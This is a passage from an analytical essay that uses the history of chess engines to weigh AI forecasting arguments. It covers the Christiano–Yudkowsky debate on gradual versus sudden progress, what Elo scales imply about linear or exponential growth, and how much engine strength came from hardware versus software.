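Computers beat ordinary club players long before they beat the champion, though. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* reports a finding by Katja Grace of AI Impacts that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Anyone watching engines pass one level of human player after another had decades of warning, even if the final match was decided within a short period.

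Christiano replied to the general argument that if Yudkowsky didn't care about benchmarks, he should name something he did care about, such as the money people pay for AI or the jobs it does. Christiano would then predict gradual progress on that instead. Yudkowsky thought this missed the difficulty, which was that forecasters don't know where on a smooth curve the important abilities lie. He argued that they could know only if they had watched AI develop on several other planets.

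Chess is an unusually easy case because the Elo formula converts a rating directly into the chance of beating a given opponent. A forecaster who knew the champion's rating could therefore work out roughly when computers would overtake the champion. No comparable formula converts Penn Treebank scores into useful abilities. The chess record supports Christiano on ratings and on games against people, but it gives little reason to think that the arrival of other abilities will be as easy to predict.

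### The contrast with Go

In Go, the ratings themselves jumped. Programs had improved fairly steadily for decades before AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

Christiano first measured this jump in stones, the unit of handicap in Go, which he used to mean a fixed difference in Elo. Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and by 2012 the best were strong amateurs. About four years later, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best 2012 programs. Christiano attributed one of these stones to more computing power during play. By these figures, the first AlphaGo was barely ahead of the trend of one stone a year.

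DeepMind's best Go program gained about eight more stones, which put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. (Christiano called the program AlphaZero, but the paper he cited is about AlphaGo Zero, its immediate predecessor.) He attributed three stones of that lead to computing power. He called this about six years ahead of schedule, and was willing to grant that DeepMind was about five years ahead of its nearest competition.

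Yudkowsky distrusted the unit used to measure progress. He asked what the chess graph would look like if it measured pawn handicaps, and worried that someone had searched after the fact for a measure that made the jump look predictable. Christiano replied that the Go trend came from a chart drawn before AlphaGo, but he also redid the calculation in Elo and concluded that he had understated the gap.

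| Estimate | Basis | Years ahead of schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 7–10 stones above trend, less 3 for computing power | 5–6 |
| Elo, unadjusted | 3,200 points at 200 a year, less the 5 years that passed | 11 |
| Elo, adjusted | Allowances for computing power and for self-play exaggerating differences | 7–9 |
| Final estimate | Best guess, all things considered | about 10 |

His estimate roughly doubled without any new games or ratings, which shows how uncertain the size of the jump is. The estimate rose from well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold to right at it.

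Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump to the small number of people working on Go, saying that a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had set the record. Yudkowsky replied that many companies had been investing billions in better software before AlphaGo, just not in that kind of software. If we can decide how narrowly to define a field after a jump has happened, we can always find that the field was neglected.

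The explanation can be tested if someone first measures the effort. Christiano said he would try to predict progress in Go from how playing strength depends on research spending. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he offered a prize of $100 to $1,000 for a plausible estimate of total investment in chess engines over time. Researchers could use such estimates for a dozen games to check whether jumps get smaller as spending rises. The explanation fits what happened in chess and Go, but it has not been seriously tested because two games are too few and neither has spending figures.

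Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one disagreement on which they could make predictions in advance. In late 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. Christiano's estimate allowed for fast progress because automated theorem proving had received little investment. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The ratio of the two probabilities makes this about two-to-one evidence for Yudkowsky, so it should change a reader's mind only a little. Still, the result surprised Christiano more than Yudkowsky, even though Christiano had accounted for the field's neglect.

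### Whether people cite chess because it is smooth

A commenter on Christiano's post about chess engines objected to the choice of chess. Problems that computers solve quickly don't have a long history, so an unusually long history of progress implies that progress was unusually slow. The consistency of the chess record also seemed to the commenter to be a result of selection, because Christiano had picked a field without one huge breakthrough. The commenter said that in other fields a single paper had reduced the computation needed by twenty orders of magnitude.

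Problems of that kind can be missing from AI Impacts' data on discontinuities. A task solved at the first serious attempt has no earlier trend to compare it with, so it can't count as a discontinuity.

Christiano conceded that people choose board games partly because there is an obvious simple way to start on them, so progress began early. He thought chess was like factoring large numbers in this way, and slightly different from recognising images. But he attributed the clean data to the fact that winning at chess has always meant the same thing, whereas researchers in image recognition kept moving on to harder tasks. He also knew of very few sudden breakthroughs that solved a problem people already cared about, because breakthroughs usually came before the problem mattered. He was interested in fields with such breakthroughs, and offered similar prizes for studies of factoring and of testing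 whether numbers are prime.

In his debate with Yudkowsky, he said that the examples of continuous progress weren't handpicked, and that he and others had been looking at every case they could find. Yudkowsky gave several counterexamples, including the first aeroplane, nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

The objection explains the slow pace of chess progress better than its smoothness. If engines had gained 500 points a year, they would have covered the whole range of the SSDF series in four years, and nobody would cite it as a forty-year record. Long records therefore favour slow fields. But a slow field can still move in leaps separated by long stalls, so the length of the chess record doesn't explain how even its gains were. Selection could explain that only if people had chosen chess after seeing the curve. To estimate fairly how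 common smooth progress is, researchers would need to list tasks before looking at their records, and include tasks that computers solved too quickly to leave a record.

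## Whether a straight line in Elo is linear or exponential progress

Both readings of the chess record rely on the Elo scale, but the same games can produce a straight line, an exponential curve or an S-curve, depending on how we turn results into numbers.

In a series of posts on the Princeton CITP blog in January 2018, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten used chess ratings to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. His chart showed that engine ratings had risen in a nearly straight line since the 1980s. Computing power had grown exponentially over that period, and he thought algorithms had improved at a similar pace. He concluded that exponential inputs had led to "merely linear" gains in chess.

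Felten reasoned that there will be no intelligence explosion if designing machines is like playing chess. Suppose a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level. It will then grow roughly as T log T over time T, which is barely faster than linear growth. Between T = 100 and T = 1,000, it increases by a factor of about 15, compared with 10 for linear growth. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) also argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of an explosion rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth.

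### Two ratings that make the same predictions

Some readers replied that Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a straight line in Elo is exponential improvement. Felten answered them in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, agreeing that exponentiating every Elo rating gives an equivalent system, which he called ExpElo.

To see why, replace each rating R with

S = 10^(R/400)

which Seven (2026), in *Aggregating Elo Ratings*, calls a player's Elo strength. The Elo formula then becomes

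E = S₁ / (S₁ + S₂)

where E is the first player's expected share of the points. A player rated 2400 has an Elo strength of 1,000,000, and one rated 2000 has 100,000. The stronger player's expected share is 1,000,000/1,100,000, or 91%, exactly as the usual formula gives for a lead of 400 points. Elo compares players by subtraction and Elo strength compares them by division, but no game result could favour one over the other.

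The ratio version is also older. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used it in a 1929 rating method, according to *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008). *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) describes chess ratings as 400 times the logarithm of such strengths, plus a constant, so the readers were right about the mathematics.

The ratio of two players' Elo strengths equals the odds between them, the number of points one should score for every point the other scores. An engine that gains 50 Elo points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(50/400), or 1.33, every year. The odds double with every 120 points gained, or every 2.4 years. Between 1984 and 2023 the top SSDF rating rose by 1,955 points, which multiplies the odds by about 77,000. Nobody could check that figure by playing games, since the weaker side would almost never score.

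These are odds in points, not in games won. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) examined 19,453 games between chess masters whose ratings were within 200 points of each other. For a given rating difference, stronger pairs drew more often. A player with a 100-point rating lead may therefore win less often when both players are very strong than when both are weaker.

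The choice between the two ratings changes Felten's conclusion about machines that design machines. SSDF's rule of thumb is that doubling processor speed adds 70 points, which multiplies Elo strength by 1.5. Elo strength therefore grows as computing power raised to the power 0.58. If we substitute this for the logarithm in Felten's calculation, intelligence grows roughly as T^2.4. A tenfold increase in T then multiplies intelligence by about 250 instead of 15, though neither result is an explosion.

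### Felten's case for Elo

Felten thought the question was which scale best captures what we mean by intelligence at a task. For chess he chose Elo, because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI. The US Chess Federation also divides players into classes (expert, A, B, C and so on), each 200 Elo points wide.

This shows little more than that people find Elo convenient. When classes have equal width in Elo, a player has the same expected score, 76%, against someone one class below. In Elo strength, the same classes would contain the same players, but each would be about 3.2 times as wide as the one below. The scale and its zero point are conventions too. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) says they follow from fixing the ratings of some historical players, which happened to put the interesting range in the positive thousands.

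People sometimes have practical reasons to prefer the other scale. Seven, who leads a working group on rules for a planned chess tour, argues for averaging Elo strengths to combine a player's slow, rapid and blitz ratings into one number. A player rated 2800 at one speed and 2400 at another would get 2696, whereas averaging the ratings themselves would give 2600. The proposal is a draft, not official policy, but it shows that a chess organisation could reasonably use either scale.

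One commenter, Sami Liedes, thought that both sides had missed the point. Liedes wrote that we can only rank players by ability, so any number attached to them is arbitrary and its growth rate is evidence of nothing. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess, but replied that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images that a recognition system gets wrong.

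Liedes's objection goes a little too far. Game results also show by how much one player outscores another, and the Elo formula uses this to make predictions that could fail. If A scores 76% against B, and B scores 76% against C, then A should score 91% against C, whereas a bare ranking predicts only that A should beat C. But Elo and Elo strength both predict the 91%, so we can't use the extra information to choose which of them to plot. Felten's example of image recognition has the same difficulty, since an error rate that halves every year falls exponentially, while its logarithm falls in a straight line.

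### What a change of scale leaves intact

Whether progress looks linear, exponential or slowing therefore depends on the chosen scale as much as on the engines. The SSDF frontier's pace fell from about 50 Elo points a year to 32 after 2015, but 77% of its rise in Elo strength since 1984 came after that year.

Jumps depend less on the choice of scale. Measured in Elo strength, the frontier grew by a factor of 5.7 in 2008, compared with 1.2 the year before and 0.97 the year after, so the jump is as obvious as it is in Elo ratings.

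The jump's size in years needs more careful interpretation. AI Impacts measured jumps against a straight line in Elo, and the table adds the results for a straight line in Elo strength.

| Year | Gain in Elo points | Discontinuity, straight line in Elo | Discontinuity, straight line in Elo strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 134 | 1.3 years | 15 years |
| 2006 | 94 | 0.7 years | 14 years |
| 2008 | 303 | 4.3 years | 108 years |
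| 2018 | 96 | 0.8 years | 23 years |

Elo strength plainly doesn't grow in a straight line, so the second trend is the wrong one to use. It puts the jump in each of these years past AI Impacts' threshold of ten years, which makes chess look like a field of large leaps. If we fit an exponential curve instead, the 2008 discontinuity is again 4.3 years. The size of a jump in years is therefore the same on both scales, provided that the trend fits the earlier data.

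A scale built for the purpose could still remove the jump. If we score each engine by the date on which any engine first reached its level, progress is perfectly steady by construction, but the scale is useless for anything else. Stalls are harder to remove, because an engine that doesn't improve on one scale doesn't improve on any. The near-standstill of 2008 to 2013 therefore shows up on any scale that doesn't magnify differences of a few points.

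### Computing power and rank

We could also measure progress by how much computing power an engine needs to reach a fixed level of play. If each doubling of computing power adds 70 Elo points and better software adds 35 points a year, the computing power needed halves every two years, so it falls exponentially while Elo rises steadily.

Experiments on old hardware suggest that the fall was large. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that a modern version of Stockfish running on a 486 processor from 1994 can match Deep Blue, a 1997 supercomputer. It estimates that the gain from better algorithms is equivalent to having about 100 times as much computing power. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8 would play at about 3000 Elo on an ordinary PC from 1997.

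Engines also reached high levels on small machines in real tournaments. Pocket Fritz 4 scored 9.5 out of 10 in Buenos Aires in 2009, a performance rating of 2938 according to ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009). HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009* reports that it ran on a phone with a 528 MHz processor. The hardware needed for a given level of play is a practical scale for progress, but it leaves out the gains from faster computers, so it measures less than a rating list does.

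Progress looks very different when measured by rank among human players. In 1983 the chess master David Levy wrote that computers were already winning against 99.5% of the world's players (quoted in Cape Argus, 2024). By this measure, computers had almost reached the top. Yet the best machine of the time, Belle, had a US rating of only 2250, according to LLNL's *look back cray blitz*. That is about 70% of the way from a beginner's rating of 800 to Garry Kasparov's peak of 2851.

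Computers took more than twenty years to pass the remaining half a percent. In 1988 Hitech reached 2405, which put it among the top 150 players in the United States, according to *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master*. *Gary K.Kasparov* puts Deep Thought, at 2552 in 1990, in the bottom half of the grandmaster range. The statistician Jeff Sonas found that by 2003 the best computers were level with the world's top 20 players, while the rest of the top 200 scored 35% to 40% against them (*Are chess computers improving faster than grandmasters?*, 2003).

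Once an engine is better than every human, its rank among human players can't improve. That rank would not show the 684 points that the SSDF frontier gained between 2006 and 2023, or the jump of 2008.

### How steady gains produce an S-curve

The score against a particular human also has a minimum and a maximum, but people pay most attention to the middle of the range. The engine that gains 50 Elo points a year on the human champion raises its score against the champion by very different amounts from year to year.

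| Engine's lead at the start of the year | Expected share at the start | Expected share a year later | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −800 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.3 |
| −400 | 9.1% | 11.8% | 2.7 |
| −200 | 24.0% | 29.7% | 5.6 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 57.1% | 7.1 |
| +350 | 88.2% | 90.9% | 2.7 |
| +750 | 98.7% | 99.0% | 0.3 |

If a program's Elo rises in a straight line, its expected score E against a fixed opponent follows an S-shaped curve over time. Each extra rating point raises E by an amount proportional to E(1 − E), which is largest when the two sides are level. The same Elo gain adds over twenty times as much to the score near equality as it does at either end of the curve.

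Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, used this pattern in "Horses", a December 2025 essay that compares AI with the engines that improved gradually for two centuries before they displaced horses. In his second example, chess, computers improved steadily but reached equality with humans suddenly. Computers gained about 50 Elo points a year, he wrote, and a human grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90% ten years later.

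The figures are inconsistent. A player needs a lead of 400 × log₁₀(9), or 382 points, to score 90%. Going from 10% to 90%, or from 382 points behind to 382 ahead, takes 763 points, which is about 15 years at 50 points a year. In ten years at that pace, an engine would go from 19% to 81%.

The real frontier moved faster than that, gaining 620 points on SSDF's list between the end of 2000 and the end of 2010. Nearly half of the gain came in 2008, so a change as fast as the one Jones describes would have depended partly on uneven progress.

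The next table uses SSDF's list to date each stage roughly. It shows the first year-end when the leading engine's rating was high enough to reduce the human's expected score to each level.

| Human's rating | Human scores 90% | Even | Human scores 10% | Years from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2200 (master) | 1985 | 1993 | 1999 | 14 |
| 2500 (grandmaster) | 1990 | 1999 | 2006 | 16 |
| 2800 (world champion) | 1997 | 2004 | 2008 | 11 |

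Only the champion's row comes close to ten years, and it ends with the 2008 jump. The dates are uncertain because SSDF's ratings don't convert neatly into human ones. Sonas found that computers' performance against people had risen by only about 30 points a year over fifteen years. At that rate, the change would take 25 years.

Results from around 2000 also rule out Jones's starting point. *Quantitative Implications of Chris Carsons' data* (Koroljow, July 2000) analysed 154 games played between computers and humans since May 1997, excluding Deep Blue's. The computers won 75, drew 56 and lost 23, for a performance rating of 2544. A grandmaster rated 2500 should score 44% against an opponent of that strength. A human would need a rating of about 2926 to score 90%, and nobody has ever reached that rating.

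Koroljow's opponents were mostly weaker than the elite, with an average rating of about 2420. But computers also did well against elite players. At Dortmund in July 2000, Deep Junior 6 faced nine opponents with an average rating of 2702. It finished with an even score, according to a forum post quoted by Hyatt (2000), and beat Peter Leko in the last round (Rediff, *Anand, Kramnik tie for title*, 2000).

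Jones's 90% fits the early 1990s better. Sonas (2003), in *Man vs Machine*, estimated that top grandmasters had been about 300 points ahead a decade earlier, which corresponds to a score of 85%. Jones's claim about the later end of the period is better supported. By SSDF's ratings, even a player rated 2800 would have scored about 8% against the leading engine of 2010.

Actual results against humans were also less smooth than the S-curve. According to Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, the top computers' performance rating against people rose 203 points, from 2444 in 1995–1997 to 2647 in 1998–2000, but only another 62 points in 2001–2003. Against players rated above 2550, computers made no progress in the last few of those years. Sonas saw no evidence in 2003 that computers were about to pull ahead and thought the two sides might still be deadlocked ten years later,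 but Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2006.

Jones's general point holds in a weaker form. A single player went from beating computers to losing to them much faster than computers climbed through the whole human range, but the change took more than a decade, and results were close to even for several of those years.

### Crossing the whole human range

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that computers took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. It measures from a 1957 program rated around 800 to Rybka 1.2, which reached 2902 on SSDF's list in 2006. That is a gain of 2,102 points, or about 43 a year.

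The evidence for the start date is weak. The rating of 800 comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it, and another unsourced chart shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950. The end date is also debatable. Ending the period with Deep Blue's win in 1997 would shorten it to 40 years, but AI Impacts pointed out that winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. Grace (2015) had earlier estimated in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* that the climb from beginner to beyond Kasparov took about four decades.

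This long climb is consistent with the faster change in Jones's example. The climb from 800 to 2851 is 2,051 points, about 2.7 times the gap between losing 90% of games against one person and winning 90%. At a steady 50 points a year, engines would need 41 years for the whole climb but only 15 to go from losing 90% to winning 90%.

A commenter on Grace's post pointed out that the width of the human range reflects training as well as talent, since even a very intelligent person who has just learned the rules plays like a beginner. The 49 years therefore measure how long engines took to get from the level of untrained humans to that of the best-trained ones. If everyone had studied chess equally hard, the range might be much narrower, and engines would have crossed it sooner.

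## How much strength comes from computing power and how much from software

As chess engines improved through the range of human playing strength, the computers running them became vastly more powerful. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) tried to measure how much of the improvement this explains by comparing chess programs' ratings with the number of positions each program examined per second.

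The history begins with Alex Bernstein's 1957 program, which ran on an IBM mainframe, and ends with Komodo 13.1 at the 2019 World Computer Chess Championship. For programs up to 2006, it uses results against people, gathered from chess associations, research papers, books and hobbyists' databases. For later programs, it uses championship games between engines, because humans could no longer compete.

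Over those six decades computing power grew about 100-million-fold, or 38% a year, and ratings rose by 37.6 Elo points a year. The straight line that best fits 31 of the programs is

Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

A program that examines 1,000 positions a second should therefore play at about 1800, and one that examines a million at about 2530. Each tenfold increase adds 242 points, or 73 per doubling, which is very close to SSDF's old rule of thumb of 70. A typical program's rating differs from the line by 180 points, or nearly five years of progress.

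Differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in ratings. Thompson and colleagues attributed the other 12% to factors such as better algorithms that didn't depend on faster computers. Their growth figures give a similar split. At 38% a year, computing power grows tenfold in about seven years. Each tenfold increase is worth 242 points, so this growth adds 34 points a year. That would leave less than 4 of the 37.6 points gained each year for software.

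### Two causes that rose together

This calculation is flawed because programmers were also improving their software throughout the period. The table shows three ways of dividing the credit if computing power grows by exactly 38% a year and ratings by exactly 34 points a year.

| True gain from ten times the computing power | Points a year from hardware | Points a year from software | Slope that a regression would give |
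|---|---|---|---|
| 242 | 34 | 0 | 242 |
| 121 | 17 | 17 | 242 |
| 0 | 0 | 34 | 242 |

All three produce the same graph, and in all three computing power accounts for 100% of the variation. A high percentage therefore shows only that ratings and computing power rose together. The date doesn't make engines stronger, yet on SSDF's list it alone accounts for 98% of the variation in the top rating, more than computing power does.

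Programs that had unusually much or little computing power for their time could help separate the effects of computing power and software. In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues tried a similar approach, comparing changes in rating with changes in computing power rather than their levels. This reduced the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in computing power from 242 rating points to 93, with a standard error of 55. Changes in computing power accounted for only 3% of the variation in rating changes, and the result was significant only at the lenient 10% level.

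This is weak evidence in either direction. The typical error in that test was 1,767 Elo points, more than the gap between a beginner and a master. The test used 82 observations and the main regression only 31, so the two can't be based on the same set of programs. The paper notes that the test is strict because it counts only immediate gains, and programmers may need time to exploit a faster machine.

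The paper's main argument that computing power causes progress is based on experiments and spending rather than statistics. Engineers in chess and the other fields studied had shown by experiment that more computing power gives better results, and the owners of these systems had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on that belief. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but not that it accounts for 88% of the progress. The paper's conclusion is more careful than that headline number, since it credits computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

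### The same program on faster computers

A better way to measure the effect of hardware is to keep the program fixed and change only how much it can compute. Ken Thompson (a different Thompson) did this with Belle by running twenty-game matches between copies that searched to different depths. The four-ply copy scored 16 of 20 points against the three-ply copy, and the five-ply copy scored 14.5 against the four-ply copy.

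His result of about 200 points per ply held for ratings between roughly 1400 and 2000. To relate it to computing power, we need to know how much faster a computer must be to search one ply deeper. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey of how fast software improves, cites an estimate by David Levy and Monty Newborn that it must be six times as fast. Ten times the speed would then add 200/log₁₀(6) = 257 points, almost exactly the slope that Thompson, Ge and Manso found. Faster hardware alone could therefore have produced the trend for programs of that era.

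That match may be partly due to luck. Twenty games determine a score only to within about 18 percentage points, and playing a program against itself exaggerates the difference. More importantly, the gains began to shrink past seven plies, at a rating of about 2000, roughly the level of the best programs in 1980.

To support the figure of 200 points per ply, Levy and Newborn argued that the best programs gained about that much for every extra ply that faster hardware gave them between 1978 and 1989. Grace found this implausible because it would mean that better software contributed almost nothing in those eleven years. Most of those programs were also rated above 2000, where Belle's results predict smaller gains.

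Later experiments used far more games. Heinz ran 17,150 games between copies of Fritz 6, a strong commercial engine, at depths from 5 to 12 plies. He showed with 95% confidence that each extra ply was worth less than the one before.

Ed Schröder, who wrote the engine Rebel, found the same with Stockfish 9. In *Experiments*, on rebel13.nl, he matched two copies of the engine, gave one twice as much time as the other, and repeated the match with longer and longer time limits.

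| Slower-thinking copy's opponent had, for 40 moves | Gain from doubling the time | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 109 | 55% |
| 30 seconds | 94 | 59% |
| 1 minute | 83 | 61% |
| 2 minutes | 66 | 63% |
| 5 minutes | 46 | 65% |
| 10 minutes | 52 | 61% |
| 20 minutes | 45 | 67% |

The fastest matches had 1,000 games each and the slowest only 100, so the last few rows are rough estimates. Schröder was surprised by how much a doubling still helped at slow speeds, because people in the late 1990s had expected engines searching 14 plies to draw nearly all their games.

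His numbers also show that the gains from separate doublings usually add up to more than the gain measured directly. Going from 15 seconds to two minutes takes three doublings, worth 109, 94 and 83 points, or 286 in total. When he matched the two speeds directly, the difference was 253. The sum was too high in six of the seven cases where his table allows the comparison, and the exception rests on matches of only 100 games. Adding up such results to estimate the gain over many doublings will therefore probably overstate it.

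### Stockfish 8 at a fraction of its speed

The longest series of matches of this kind comes from *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* by Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong. He started from Stockfish 8's CCRL rating of 3302 on a 2.4 GHz Athlon processor. At 40 moves in 15 minutes, the engine could examine about 17.5 million nodes per move on that computer. He then played it against a copy limited to half as many nodes, played that copy against one limited to half of its nodes, and continued for twelve halvings.

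The table sets his results beside those of a similar experiment with Houdini 3, an engine from 2013. The node counts are rounded.

| Nodes per move | Stockfish 8 gains | Houdini 3 gains |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 335 | 280 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 201 | 237 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 277 | 208 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 86 | 179 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 175 | 156 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 53 | 136 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 67 | 134 |
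| 512,000 to 1 million | 108 | 115 |
| 1 to 2 million | 35 | 93 |
| 2 to 4 million | 28 | 79 |
| 4 to 8 million | 20 | |
| 8 to 16 million | 14 | |

Halving Stockfish's computing power six times from full speed, a 64-fold cut, lowered its rating by 272 points. Six more halvings lowered it by another 1,127. The same proportional change in hardware therefore made about four times as much difference on a slow computer as on a fast one, so no single figure for "points per doubling" can be right for the whole history of computer chess.

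The overall pattern is more reliable than the individual numbers. Hippke played 1,000 games per match in the lower half but only 100 in the upper half, where a difference of 14 points is well within the margin of error. His figures for fast computers also look too low. At about the same pace, Schröder found that a doubling was worth 80 to 95 points to Stockfish 9, and Houdini still gained 79 at four million nodes.

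Hippke's engines had no opening book, so they may have kept reaching similar drawn positions, which would hide part of the difference in strength. Whatever the cause, the curve probably flattens less sharply at the top than his table suggests.

### An old program against a new one

The opposite experiment keeps the computer fixed and changes the program. Albert Silver went further after hearing two strong players claim that engines had improved for ten years only because computers had. In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) pitted the engine of that name, running on a smartphone, against a leading 2006 engine on a desktop that was fifty times faster. According to Regan, the phone won easily. Eight years of software improvements, including the jump of 2008, had outweighed the desktop's speed advantage.

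Hippke wanted to compare engines further apart in age, so he chose Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, he reports that a current Stockfish won all 1,000 games against it on a modern PC.

When one engine wins every game, the result gives only a minimum for the difference in strength. If Rebel had more than a 0.3% chance of drawing each game, it would have lost a thousand in a row less than one time in twenty. A draw is worth half a point, so Rebel's expected share of the points was probably below 0.15%, which means Stockfish was at least 1,130 rating points stronger. The rating list Hippke consulted has almost the same gap between Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13, even though Rebel's rating there comes from a 90 MHz Pentium.

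A modern PC should have narrowed the gap. Perhaps Rebel gained little from the faster machine, or the adapter program that connected it to the test software held it back. The Elo formula may also be inaccurate for players this far apart in strength.

Hippke got a usable measurement from two engines that were closer together, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. He found that the older version needed about 32 times as much computing power as the newer one to play equally well (his range was 30 to 35). A good desktop processor from 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one from 2013. Over those eight years, better software was therefore equivalent to about five doublings of computing power, compared with about three from better hardware.

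He also gave Stockfish 3 the eightfold hardware advantage alone, and it made up 189 points. To calculate what share of progress this represented, he needed the total difference between the two versions, and he found two figures. The Stockfish team's own tests, which match each version against earlier ones, put it at 631 points, while CCRL, which tests them against many engines, put it at 379. The team's figure was two-thirds higher because matches between versions of the same engine had inflated the gain.

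The hardware therefore closed 30% of the larger gap or 50% of the smaller one. Hippke concluded that computing power explained 30–50% of progress and algorithms 50–70%.

His own results support the smaller gap. If three doublings added 189 points, each added 63, and the five doublings that brought the old engine level added about 315, which is much closer to 379 than to 631.

However, his percentages probably overstate hardware's share. CCRL adjusts for differences between computers, so its 379 points measure only the gain from software, and the gain from faster hardware must be added. If eight times the speed was worth about 189 points to the new version too, the total gain was 568 points, a third of it from hardware. With the team's inflated figure, hardware's share would be under a quarter.

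All these games lasted 30 seconds or less. Hippke expected slower games to give similar results but hadn't tested any. Stockfish 13 had a neural network, so the software gain includes a change of method as well as eight years of small improvements.

### Software that needs a big computer

Comparisons of old and new programs depend on which computer they run on, as Christiano pointed out in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the post that prompted Hippke's later tests. He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Ratings and processor speeds give a rough idea of the first two contributions, but both estimates include some of the effect of adaptation and don't show it separately.

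Pruning shows how adaptation works. Suppose each extra ply multiplies the work by six in an old program and by two in a new one that prunes heavily.

| Nodes per move | Old program's depth | New program's depth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 plies | 10.0 plies | 6.1 |
| 1 million | 7.7 plies | 19.9 plies | 12.2 |
| 1 billion | 11.6 plies | 29.9 plies | 18.3 |

The new program's lead in search depth over the old one triples as the computer gets faster, though neither program has changed. Pruning also makes the program miss some good moves, so it may not strengthen play at all until the search is deep enough.

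In an extreme example, Schröder's tests at rebel13.nl limited Stockfish 8 and his older-style engine ProDeo to the same nominal depth. ProDeo scored 92% when both searched four plies, but only 44% at ten plies and 30% at twelve. The tests show that Stockfish's search is worth little when it is shallow. They don't show that ProDeo was the better program for a slow computer, because Stockfish skips most of the moves that ProDeo examines and so uses less computing power to reach the same depth.

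Engines also differ in how much they gain from extra time. Schröder compared two CEGT lists, one of which gives each engine five times as long as the other. On the slower list, Stockfish 9 gained 5 points relative to the field, Shredder 13 lost 31, and the much weaker Alfil 15.4 gained 122. Some of this is noise, because an engine needed only 300 games to be included.

To measure adaptation, Christiano proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its own day, and the experimenter reduces the new engine's computing power until the two are level. This measures how much better the software has become at what the old programmers were trying to do. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the old engine gets as much extra computing power as it needs to keep up. The size of that increase reflects both the general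 improvement and the adaptation. In his example, the new engine needs only 1% of the old hardware's computing power, while the old engine would need 10,000 times that of the new hardware.

The match on old hardware understates what programmers could do today, because almost nobody tries to write engines for slow computers any more. Hippke explained that developers test their changes in very short games on modern machines and tune for competitions with games of up to 90 minutes, so they don't optimize an engine's strength at tiny node counts. But new engines also have advantages that don't come from clever computation during the game. Their developers may have tuned them on large computers, and they can use tables of solved endgames that fill 140 terabytes. Hippke estimated that these tables add about 50 points and thought that opening books and extra memory mattered less.

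Christiano used Hippke's results to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship. He estimated that a team with modern software could have won that title with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, and that a team with modern hardware could have won it for far less than a thousandth of the winner's spending on computing. At the 1995 level of play, hardware had therefore improved several times more than software, even though investment in software had grown much faster.

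He reached the opposite conclusion for the playing strength of engines in 2015. Old programs could barely reach that level on any computer, so better software was essential. That agrees with Rebel's thousand losses and with the 32-fold advantage of Stockfish 13 over a version only eight years older. Measured in computing power, eight years of software progress at the modern level were worth nearly as much as two decades of software progress at the 1995 level.

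Hippke's other results fit this. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, he found that Stockfish 8's advantage over older engines shrank on the very slow PCs of the 386 era. He also found that the neural-network engine Lc0 needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a 1990s PC. On fast hardware, neural-network engines could beat conventional ones.

His estimate of how many years the better software gained changed between experiments. The original test put Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level on a 1994 PC. When he repeated it using chess benchmarks from real old computers instead of a general measure of processor speed, the date moved to 1997. Ordinary engines on ordinary PCs reached that level in about 2006, so the better software gained roughly ten years.

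One of Christiano's readers suggested a formula for the whole pattern. Suppose that an engine's rating grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of its computing power, plus a steady gain from software. Computing power grows exponentially, so its logarithm grows in proportion to time *t*, and

rating = a × log(t) + b × t

The yearly gain is then a/t from hardware and b from software. Hardware contributes more at first, but its contribution halves every time *t* doubles, and after *t* = a/b software contributes more. So hardware could have driven most of the early progress and little of the recent progress without any sudden change.

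### Why the estimates differ

The estimates for the share due to computing power range from 88% to less than a third.

| Estimate | Period | What it compares | Share for computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
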